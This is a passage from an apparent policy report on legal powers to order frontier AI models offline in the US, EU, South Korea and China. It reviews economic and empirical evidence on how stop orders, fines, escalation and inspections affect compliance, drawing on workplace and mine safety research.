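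The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials, including the President, restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under its Section 8 or another law that expressly refers to that section. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could argue that a homeland security order issued because of such a risk was unenforceable.

| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
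|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill | Bill |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger for stopping a model | "Necessary and appropriate" | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident |
| Models used only inside the company | Generally not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| When a company must obey | By the date the Commission sets | From service, on the order's timeline | As soon as practicable |
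| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it by the deadline. If it doesn't, he will be well placed to reintroduce the bill, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus.

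The lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee session to amend the bill and for new language on containing AI systems. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite reporting by Politico that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't yet agreed to the changes.

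The main dispute is about state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this and to the lack of a whistleblower channel in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of her new version, which would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text still hadn't appeared.

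### What American states and the White House can require

The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws the bill was aimed at. California's and New York's are mainly disclosure laws. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or much sooner if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets an official order a model offline. Trahan's office describes the Illinois law as closely related to the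 other two.

So even the July version of the FRONTIER Act wouldn't have taken a stop power away from California or New York. Its wording might not have prevented a state from creating one either, because the ban on new state duties covered disclosure, audits and incident reports, and the rule making section 8 the only route to an emergency order applied only to federal officials. A court might still have found that a state shutdown order conflicted with the federal scheme.

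The federal government currently relies mostly on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they might apply. The auditors could provide a future regulator with useful evidence, but under a voluntary accord they can't order a company to stop anything.

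### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the science ministry broad powers but backs them with a very small penalty. The ministry can demand records from a company, inspect it and, if it finds a violation, order the company to stop or correct it, all without going to court first. But a company that ignores the order faces an administrative fine of at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. That amount is negligible for a large developer, so the order's force depends on the company's concern for its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

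China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. Where other laws don't already set a punishment, the authorities can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct a violation by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service. In serious cases, they can do this without a warning first. Providers must also cooperate with inspections by explaining where their training data came from and how their algorithms work.

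The Chinese power covers different dangers from the American bills. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and the violations include content the state forbids as well as threats to safety. An official could use them to suspend a chatbot over a political answer, but not to stop a company from running a dangerous model in its own laboratory without offering it to the public.

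### The case for a statutory stop power, and the objections

The simplest argument for a law is that governments will try to stop a model they consider dangerous whether or not they have a suitable power. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic. A statute can at least require reasons, deadlines and a way to get the restrictions lifted. Lieu argued, in a statement quoted by Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The case for process is probably stronger than the case for authority. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would get a written explanation of the order and, within weeks, a hearing. The order would expire unless the government justified it again, and Congress would get a copy within three days.

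The bill would still leave some room for improvisation, because its ban on other routes applies only to restrictions based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that wanted to avoid section 8 could cite another reason, such as protecting exports or controlling government purchases, and a developer would then have to persuade a judge that this reason was a pretext.

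Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, raises several objections in Reason's article. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about fast-moving attacks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that OpenAI's account of the July breach came out five days after Hugging Face's, and an attack can be over in hours. An order to a developer also can't recall stolen weights. The power looks more useful against dangers that last for weeks, such as a model that is on sale after people have learned to defeat one of its safeguards.

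Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing to be safer. That could well happen with the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The objection is weaker against the emergency power, because not presenting an imminent catastrophic risk isn't a standard that a company can comfortably meet and then forget about.

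The most serious objection is that officials could use provisional orders arbitrarily, to punish a company or help its rival. A frontier developer that loses its main product for 45 days could permanently lose major customers, and it couldn't get a judge to examine the evidence in that time unless the Secretary issued a final order. There is precedent for this, since the Mine Act also bars temporary relief from imminent danger orders. But career inspectors issue those orders, usually for one part of one mine, while a political appointee would hold the power to suspend a frontier model.

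Events this autumn make that worry more concrete. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on a company suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips. The department says it followed proper procedure, and nobody has shown otherwise. But under section 8, the same official would decide whether one of Nvidia's largest customers could keep its model running.

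Section 8 has some protections against this. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. But the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so the public might learn of a provisional order only from the company or from Congress. Letting a judge suspend a provisional order within a few days, as British tribunals can with a prohibition notice, would solve much of the problem. However, a judge with only a few days to study the evidence could easily make a mistake and put a dangerous model back into use.

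A Secretary could also abuse the power by never using it. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order people out, whereas the Secretary "may" act, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that nothing in the bill obliges the Secretary to respond to a warning. Only the licensed outside assessors that the largest developers must hire would have to send one. They would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, but the commentary estimates that only about five companies are large enough to need an assessor. The department could order extra assessments of those companies and see the material behind them, so the commentary slightly overstates the problem when it says the bill gives the department no power to subpoena records or demand documents. If a smaller developer had just trained a frontier model, the Secretary could order a shutdown but would have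 to find evidence for it without these assessments.

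## Why speed and escalation might change behaviour

An order to stop work on a dangerous scaffold protects the people on and under it that day. Its effect on safety elsewhere depends on how other companies respond to knowing that an inspector can stop them too. Economists usually analyse that response with a simple model in which a company obeys a rule only when disobeying would cost it more.

### Fines and stoppages

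Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, traces the model to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. If complying costs $c$, the chance of detection is $p$ and the fine is $F$, the company complies when

$$c \le pF$$

Suppose a factory can save £20,000 by leaving a guard off a machine. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined £50,000, the expected penalty is £5,000, so the factory leaves the guard off.

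Real penalties can fall far short of what is needed to make firms comply. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, applied the model to the main US law on minimum wages and overtime. Even the most egregious first-time violators would need to expect at least a one in three chance of detection before complying made financial sense, and a typical repeat violator could need to expect more than a 78% chance. For some companies in high-risk sectors, the chance of a federal inspection may be as low as 2% a year, or less than 10% over five years.

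Governments can't simply raise fines until breaking the rules is unprofitable. Heyes notes that statutes often cap fines, that severe but rare penalties look arbitrary, and that a company can't pay more than it has. Some large companies put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

An immediate order adds a cost that doesn't depend on a statutory maximum. If a stoppage costs the company $L$ a day and repairing the fault takes $T$ days, the condition becomes

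$$c \le p(F + LT)$$

In the factory example, a six-day stoppage costing £30,000 a day would raise the total cost of getting caught from £50,000 to £230,000. The expected penalty would then be £23,000, so fitting the guard in advance would be cheaper.

The order also gives the company a reason to fit the guard quickly after detection. Each day of delay costs another £30,000, so the company should be willing to pay nearly that much extra for a repair crew that can finish a day earlier. A fixed fine gives it no reason to hurry, because the fine is the same whether the company fits the guard tomorrow or next month.

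Stopping the work may also give companies less reason to fight the case. Heyes describes a model by the economist Kambhu in which companies can reduce their fines by cleaning up or by hiring lawyers. In this model, tightening the legal standard can make violators pollute more, because they spend more on lawyers. Most immediate orders stay in force during an appeal. Good lawyers may eventually get such an order overturned, but repairing the fault is usually a quicker way to restart production.

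But the cost of a stoppage depends on how profitable the activity is, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. A busy factory with a moderate hazard could lose far more than a nearly exhausted mine with a severe one. A developer ordered to stop using an unreleased AI model might lose research time but no immediate sales.

A faster order also doesn't make detection more likely. If the chance of detection in the factory example were 2% instead of 10%, the expected penalty would be £4,600 even with the six-day stoppage, and the factory would again leave the guard off.

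The chance of detection may fall, because a company that could lose weeks of production has more reason to hide its problems. In another model that Heyes describes, companies can invest in making themselves hard to inspect, for example by building clean but useless areas of a plant for inspectors to sample. More frequent inspections or harsher penalties can then make pollution worse, whereas more thorough inspections encourage companies to use equipment that is easier to check.

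Harsh penalties can also discourage companies from reporting their own failures. In Heyes's example, oil tanker captains who expect a ruinous penalty for a spill may not report it, which delays the clean-up. AI regulators would face the same problem. If Anthropic had expected its review of its own tests to lead to a 45-day suspension, it might have reviewed them less thoroughly.

### Getting more from a capped fine

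The simple model does not easily explain why so many companies obey the law. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American companies mostly complied with pollution rules even though regulators rarely punished them. Heyes takes Connecticut as a typical example from Harrington's data. In an average year the state recorded about 800 violations, imposed penalties in 21 cases and charged an average of $221.

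Harrington's explanation was that regulators could treat companies differently according to their records. They could watch most companies lightly, move any violator they caught into a group they watched closely, and let it out once an inspection showed it was complying. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested this idea in a laboratory, with numbers small enough to follow by hand.

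| | Lightly watched group | Closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught violating | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
| How a company leaves the group | An inspector catches it violating | An inspector finds it complying, which gives it a 90% chance of release |

Suppose complying costs 200 per period. In a one-off decision, a company would violate in either group, because even in the closely watched group the expected fine is only 150. Now suppose there is always a 90% chance of another period. Complying in the closely watched group still costs 50 more than violating, but it also gives the company a 45% chance of release into the lightly watched group (a 50% chance of inspection times a 90% chance of release afterwards). That move would save the company about 277 in future costs. After allowing for the chance that there is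 no next period, the prospect of release is worth about 112, more than twice the extra cost of complying.

By the same calculation, a firm would be better off complying as long as compliance cost less than about 350, even though the expected fine is 150. Economists call this leverage. The difference between the two groups gives the regulator the extra deterrence without raising the maximum fine.

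A regulator's leverage depends heavily on the conditions for getting off its watch list. If the chance of release after a good inspection falls from 90% to 10%, a company with a compliance cost of 200 does better to keep violating and pay the fines. A regulator that never releases anyone removes much of the reason to improve.

The 114 students in the experiment only partly followed the theory's predictions. When compliance cost 200 and the chance of release was 90%, they should always have complied in the closely watched group and never in the other. They actually complied 63% of the time in the closely watched group and 11% in the other. Cason and Gangadharan think people tend to choose the more profitable option, but not reliably. They also cite some evidence from real companies. Helland found that US regulators inspected pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after catching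 a violation, and Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites slightly deterred later violations.

In the example, a company following the best strategy violates whenever it is lightly watched and complies only about 31% of the time overall. That is much better than never complying, but few people would accept it for a hazard as serious as a mine roof collapse. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that dividing companies into two groups gives the regulator no advantage if it wants full compliance. A company that always complies never enters the closely watched group, so the threat in the lightly watched group has to be enough on its own to make it comply.

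The result may also fail when companies differ or the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs them, as Raymond (1999) found in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. Shimshack and Ward (2018) add that frequent violators aren't always the best targets for extra punishment. Some may violate often because compliance is very expensive for them, and a tougher response might change their behaviour less than an occasional violator's.

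Under section 104(d) of the US Mine Act, one unwarrantable failure exposes a mine to immediate withdrawal orders for later ones. The extra penalty is lost production, so the mine can't treat it as a small, predictable fee.

### Escalation in US air pollution enforcement

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) provides the best estimate of how much escalation matters in practice. It examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state regulators enforced the Clean Air Act. Regulators could label plants with repeated or particularly serious violations "high priority violators". Labelled plants faced more inspections and higher fines, and could lose the label only by resolving every outstanding violation.

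A Texas refinery shows how this worked. In 2011, workers there closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting pressure caused a leak that included benzene. Regulators classified the refinery as a high priority violator. When it had another small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, they doubled the fine. More releases and higher fines followed until the refinery made two investments in pollution control. It returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

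The study covers 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013, with over 2.3 million quarterly observations. A 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues gives these averages for each quarter:

| Status | Chance of inspection | Average fine |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

The average fine for high priority violators was about 13 times that for regular violators, while the estimated damage from their pollution was only about twice as high. Regulators therefore fined violators with bad records far more than their extra pollution alone would explain.

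To find out what this achieved, the researchers built a model in which each violating plant decides every quarter whether to invest in pollution control. A plant weighs the cost of investing against the inspections, fines and loss of reputation it expects if it waits. The researchers inferred these costs from what plants did. In a simple version of the model, investing was as costly to a plant as a $480,000 fine, and each quarter spent as a high priority violator was as costly as a $10,900 fine, on top of any real fines.

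They then simulated a system without escalation, in which comparable plants faced the same fines whether they were regular or high priority violators, and the label itself imposed no burden. When total fines stayed the same, pollution damage rose by 164%. Keeping pollution at its original level required fines to rise by 519%.

Most of the effect comes from differences in costs between plants. Under escalation, a plant that can fix its problems cheaply does so early, while one with higher costs waits until it becomes a high priority violator and faces large fines. With a flat fine, some plants never find it worth investing, and in the draft the share of high priority violators rose from 1.3% to 30%. When the researchers assumed instead that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation still raised pollution damage, but by only about 21%, so the direction of the result is more convincing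 than its size.

Another reason to be cautious about the size of the estimated benefit is that the researchers had only two years of emissions data and used average pollution levels for plants of each status to estimate what would happen under other policies. If high priority violators pollute more for reasons an investment wouldn't change, such as being larger, the simulation could overstate the benefit of bringing them back into compliance.

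The study gives little support for making the top penalties even harsher. Doubling fines for high-priority violators reduced estimated pollution damage by less than 3%. The large gain came from a clear difference between the levels, which the existing system already had.

It is also evidence about escalation rather than speed. The Texas refinery kept operating and having releases while regulatory pressure on it built up over more than a year. Such a delay may be tolerable when harm accumulates gradually, but it would be a terrible way to deal with an explosive build-up of gas in a mine. Plants often remained in violation even after they invested. Among high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49% were back in compliance, 26% had become regular violators and 25% were still high priority violators.

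### Persuading first

The economic models treat companies as if they cared only about costs. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argued that this is often wrong, and proposed what has become the best-known theory of how regulators should escalate. The book drew partly on Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mining, pharmaceutical companies and nursing homes, where he met managers who spent heavily to comply even when they knew that doing nothing carried almost no legal risk. Some said they did it because it was the law, others because they agreed with the inspector about what residents needed.

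Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion at the wide base. If that fails, the regulator moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the base, partly because everyone knows the regulator can escalate. In *Responsive regulation*, on his website, Braithwaite describes starting at the base as a presumption, which leaves room for exceptions.

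Ayres and Braithwaite put persuasion first partly because it is cheap, so inspectors can spend more time in mines and less in court. It also works better where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI. Most importantly, they thought treating conscientious managers as criminals would insult them and destroy the goodwill that made them comply. Companies that resent an inspector may share tactics for resisting inspections or look for loopholes. The search for loopholes encourages regulators to write more rules and companies to follow only the wording of those rules.

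They also thought that persuasion would fail without a credible threat behind it. They cited Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience with US price controls in the Second World War that 20% of companies would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if they believed the government would punish the dishonest 5%.

Fast escalation could undermine this system by skipping the steps that build cooperation. If the first thing a company receives from the regulator is a shutdown order, it may conclude that it gains nothing by being helpful. The damage could last. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) points out that it can be hard to return to friendly persuasion after using tough sanctions. Losing cooperation would be especially harmful in countries such as Britain and the United States, where government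 testers see unreleased frontier AI models largely because companies agree to show them.

The usual reply is that some hazards need immediate action. Baldwin and Black note that a potentially catastrophic risk may require the regulator to go straight to the upper levels of enforcement. They would also start higher when a problem comes mainly from companies known to ignore advice. The rendering company in Eccles kept working after it received a prohibition notice, so a friendly conversation is unlikely to have stopped it.

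Regulators can sometimes try persuasion even in urgent cases. OSHA inspectors first ask the employer to move workers out of danger, and asking takes only a few minutes. An AI regulator could phone a developer in the morning and, if it refused, issue an order that afternoon. Steps that take months in an ordinary case can sometimes fit into a day if the regulator has already decided what it will ask for and when it will stop waiting.

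The theory behind the pyramid supports a quick response once a company has refused to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite build on work by John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a repeated game in which each side can gain by exploiting the other's cooperation. He recommended tit for tat, in which the regulator cooperates first, retaliates as soon as the company cheats, and forgives as soon as it stops. A slow regulator would let an evasive company cheat for several rounds before punishing it. But the strategy requires the regulator to notice the cheating, which may be much harder when inspecting an AI model than when inspecting a scaffold.

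An order to stop doesn't have to be a punishment. British inspectors can issue a prohibition notice without finding a breach of the law, so they can tell a manager that the stairs are unsafe without accusing anyone of neglecting them. The manager may still be furious about the lost production, but a regulator that can stop an activity without first deciding whether anyone is to blame should be able to act fast and keep more of the goodwill that Ayres and Braithwaite want to protect.

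### How sure should an inspector be?

A regulator that is willing to act fast still needs to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose that stopping an activity costs $C$ a day and that the hazard, if it is real, causes an average of $H$ a day in harm. An order removes a share $e$ of that harm. If the probability that the hazard is real is $p$, the order prevents $peH$ of expected harm a day, so it is worth issuing when

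$$p > \frac{C}{eH}$$

If $C = 2$ and $H = 20$, in thousands of pounds, and the order would remove the hazard completely, the inspector should stop the activity when the probability is above 10%. Most orders issued near that threshold would turn out to be unnecessary. If the order would remove only a quarter of the harm, the threshold rises to 40%. The notice that Add Prop received before the Putney accident might have been able to prevent only part of the harm, if the real danger was its untrained staff.

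The probability that a finding is correct depends on how good the inspection is. If 50 of 1,000 similar sites (5%) have the hazard, inspectors who detect 80% of real hazards will find 40 of them. If they also raise false alarms at 10% of the 950 safe sites, that adds 95 incorrect findings, and 40 of the 135 findings, or about 30%, will be correct. If they raise false alarms at only 2% of safe sites, that adds 19 incorrect findings, and about 68% of findings will be correct.

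| Evidence | Probability that the hazard is real | Order removes all the harm (threshold 10%) | Order removes a quarter (threshold 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection yet | 5% | Don't stop | Don't stop |
| Finding, with 10% false alarms | 30% | Stop | Don't stop |
| Finding, with 2% false alarms | 68% | Stop | Stop |

If an order would remove the whole hazard, even the less reliable inspection justifies stopping the activity at once. Waiting would cost an average of £4,000 a day ($0.3 \times 20 - 2$, in thousands), so the regulator should issue the order and do any further tests during the stoppage. If the order would remove only a quarter of the harm, the less reliable finding isn't enough to justify it, and the regulator needs either better evidence or an order that removes more of the harm. Without one of these, the power to act faster would mostly lead the regulator to make mistakes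 sooner.

In the example, harm accumulates at a steady daily rate, but many of the worst harms, such as a worker's death, are irreversible. Since a factory can restart after a mistaken stoppage, this is a reason to act on a lower probability than the formula suggests, especially if the order is short and easy to lift. However, stoppages can also do lasting damage, since a small company may go bankrupt before it can restart.

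The formula also leaves out an order's effect on other companies. Shimshack and Ward, cited by Blundell and colleagues, found that stronger enforcement can lead even compliant plants to cut their emissions. An order may be worth issuing below the threshold if it makes managers elsewhere fix their own hazards, but the threshold should be higher if it makes them hide hazards or stop reporting them.

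If the threat of orders made sites safer, inspection findings would also become less reliable. Suppose it cut the share of sites with the hazard from 5% to 1%. With 10% false alarms, a finding would be correct only about 7% of the time, which is too low to justify stopping even when the order would remove all the harm. The regulator would need more reliable inspections to keep using the power sensibly, but with fewer accidents, it would probably be harder to argue for funding them.

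## What workplace and mine inspections do to injury rates

California's workplace safety inspectorate, Cal/OSHA, used to choose some inspection sites at random from companies in dangerous industries, which let researchers test whether inspections make workplaces safer. Ordinary inspection records can't show this because inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt or has complained. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that inspected sites therefore differ from the rest before anyone arrives. Comparing them with uninspected sites can make inspections look useless or even harmful, while comparing the same sites before and after a visit can make inspections look much more effective than they are, because a better year usually follows an unusually bad one.

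Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injury rates at the inspected sites fell by 9.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%). The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with a wider interval of 8% to 51%. The researchers found no evidence that inspected companies lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

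The study is not quite a true randomised experiment. The US Department of Labor, in a review also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, notes that the researchers didn't have the lists from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sites, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected companies in the same industries and regions. Inspectors could also skip some listed sites. The department therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. But the two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, so a large bias seems unlikely.

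The benefit may have taken years to appear. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a review for the health research network Cochrane, give the Californian results by length of follow-up:

| Time since inspection | Change in injury rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one year | −2% | −12% to +9% |
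| About two years | −13% | −25% to +2% |
| About four years | −23% | −36% to −8% |

If fixing the specific hazards inspectors found had prevented most of the injuries, much of the benefit should have appeared in the first year. A benefit that grows slowly is more consistent with managers changing how they train people or maintain equipment. The intervals overlap so much that the growth could be due to chance. If the growth is real, though, an order that covers only one machine or scaffold would miss much of what an inspection can achieve.

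A much larger test came from a federal programme, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting, which sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and often used a lottery to choose which to visit in a given year. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, Arnold Ventures' summary of a study it funded, covers 13,251 of these workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over four years, the sites selected by lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected sites, so the estimated effect of an actual visit is higher, at 4%, or 0.8 injuries. Despite the large sample, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

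A later paper by the same researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), found a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Part of the difference probably comes from how they treated the comparison group. Within three years, OSHA inspected 24% of the sites that the lottery had passed over, compared with 80% of the sites in the other group. Dividing the earlier 3% effect by that 56-point difference gives about 5% per inspection. The 2023 estimate also covers a longer period, which would matter if the benefit grows over time, as it seemed to in California.

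Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent between about $1,400 and $4,300 for every serious injury it prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs. OSHA could also have chosen different sites to inspect without any new enforcement power. Johnson and colleagues estimate that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where a visit was likely to prevent the most injuries, and nearly as many by inspecting the sites where it expected the most injuries to occur.

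A randomised trial in Ontario was less encouraging. Mischke and colleagues report that after an average of 21 months, the workplaces chosen for inspection had 4% more injuries than the comparison group. The confidence interval ran from 10% fewer to 21% more, so the trial couldn't rule out an effect as large as California's. The Ontario labour ministry had also visited 22% of the comparison group, which would have made any benefit look smaller.

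These results are compatible. A routine inspection of a dangerous workplace probably prevents between a few percent and a tenth of its injuries over the following years, if the inspectorate has enough staff to do it properly. The California State Auditor has since found that Cal/OSHA didn't always document that employers had fixed the hazards it cited, and that 32% of its posts were vacant in 2023–24. The effect that Levine and colleagues measured in data from 1996 to 2006 may well be smaller today.

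### Effects on other companies

An inspection can also change behaviour at workplaces the inspector never visits, if managers there hear about it. In 2009 OSHA began publicising large penalties. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), the policy required a press release for any violation that led to a fine of at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

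The threshold created a natural experiment. A company fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to estimate how publicity affects other workplaces. After a press release, those workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggested that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

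The result is about publicity rather than the size of the fine or the speed of the response, but it suggests that an immediate order could do much more good if other companies find out about it. An entry on HSE's public register probably attracts less attention than a story in the local paper. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government wouldn't have to publish a provisional order. Other developers would probably hear rumours, but they might not learn what the developer that received the order had done wrong, which they would need to know to check their own models.

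### Why two reviews disagree

The two main reviews of this research disagree about how strong the evidence is. The economist Emile Tompa led *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (2016), which drew on 43 studies. According to the Institute for Work & Health, where Tompa works, his team found strong evidence that inspections leading to citations or penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties don't. Mischke and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, rated the evidence as low or very low in quality, and called the effect of fines uncertain.

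Much of the disagreement is about how to grade evidence. Tompa's team used a "best-evidence" approach, which rates a finding as stronger when more good studies agree on it. Cochrane reviewers start from each study's design. They give randomised trials a high initial rating and observational studies, which simply record what happened to inspected companies, a low one, however many of them agree. All but two of the studies that Mischke and colleagues used to measure effects were observational, so their evidence was very unlikely to be rated highly.

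Cochrane's caution seems right for the claim about penalties. Agreement between studies is reassuring only if they don't share the same bias, and these probably do, because inspectors penalise companies where they find something wrong. When an inspection ends without a penalty, there was often little to fix, so the visit would have little effect on injuries even if penalties were useless. Attaching a fine to every visit might therefore reduce injuries less than Tompa's results suggest.

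Individual studies of penalties also show mixed results. Mischke and colleagues describe one in which inspections with penalties reduced injuries at small manufacturers by 7% in the short term but had no effect later. In another, higher penalties improved compliance among small woodworking firms, but the same researcher found no such effect among large construction companies. A fine large enough to deter a small firm may be too small to deter a large one, as the simple economic model of compliance would predict.

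Both reviews found that the first inspection of a workplace improves compliance more than later ones. That gives inspectors some reason to insist on the important repairs at the first visit rather than at later ones. However, the first inspection may have a larger effect simply because companies fix the cheap problems first, so only the expensive ones remain at later inspections.

Another weakness of nearly all this research is that the injury figures come from the companies themselves. A company may report fewer injuries after an inspection because it is safer, or because it wants to avoid another visit. It may also report more because the inspector has told it to keep better records. Deaths are much harder to hide, but they are rare, and none of the studies in the Cochrane review measured the effect on deaths alone.

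### Orders and citations in mines

MSHA has to inspect every surface mine in America at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, so researchers can't compare inspected mines with uninspected ones, as they could with workplaces in California. They can still compare what inspectors do at each mine, and mines are one of the few places where anyone has tested withdrawal orders separately.

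*Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management* (Yorio, Willmer and Haight, 2014) followed more than 13,000 mines in two periods. It estimated how each additional order or citation in one year changed the number of injuries in the next, after adjusting for the mine's workforce, working hours and earlier injuries.

| One additional enforcement action | Fewer injuries next year, 2003–2005 | Fewer injuries next year, 2006–2010 |
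|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal order | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Citation of any kind | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Citation for high negligence or reckless disregard | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Citation for a missing or inadequate safety plan | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Citation for failing to check for hazards | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Citation for failing to follow up after an injury | 18.5% | 10.1% |

At a mine with ten injuries a year, one more withdrawal order is estimated to prevent less than a tenth of an injury in the following year. Larger fines had no meaningful effect either. The citations that seemed to reduce injuries were about how managers plan, carry out checks and learn from accidents.

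Yorio and colleagues suggest that these citations teach managers how to prevent accidents, whereas most citations only point out a particular hazard. That fits the slow improvement in California. The most striking number in the table, 18.5%, is also the least reliable. It comes from just two rules, one about investigating accidents and one about following up on hearing loss. An average mine received about one citation under them every 50 years, so the estimate depends on a small number of unusual mines. Mines that don't investigate their accidents may also not report all of them.

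The disappointing result for withdrawal orders isn't good evidence that they fail. An order is mainly meant to prevent an accident that day or that week, and a study that measures only the following year's injuries misses that benefit. Inspectors also issue more orders at more dangerous mines. If the adjustment for earlier injuries doesn't fully account for that danger, the orders will look less effective than they are. The study also counts all withdrawal orders together, so an order over an explosive build-up of gas counts the same as one over a minor violation that the operator didn't fix on time.

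An earlier study of underground coal mines, Kniesner and Leeth's *Data Mining Mining Data*, shows how much the estimated effect of enforcement can depend on the researcher's choices. Kniesner and Leeth used MSHA records from 1983 to 1997 and tried more than 200 versions of their statistical model. Most showed no significant effect on safety, and with that many versions, a few would appear to show a benefit by chance even if enforcement did nothing. Yorio and colleagues later cited the study as finding a benefit, while Mischke and colleagues cited it as finding none.

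### The pattern-of-violations power

The Mine Act lets MSHA escalate well beyond a single withdrawal order. If MSHA decides that a mine has a pattern of "significant and substantial" violations, meaning ones reasonably likely to cause a serious injury, it can issue a pattern-of-violations notice. After that, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, every new violation of this kind brings an order to withdraw miners from the affected area. This continues until MSHA inspects the entire mine and finds no such violation. Unlike orders under section 104(d), these orders don't require the inspector to find that the operator was seriously at fault.

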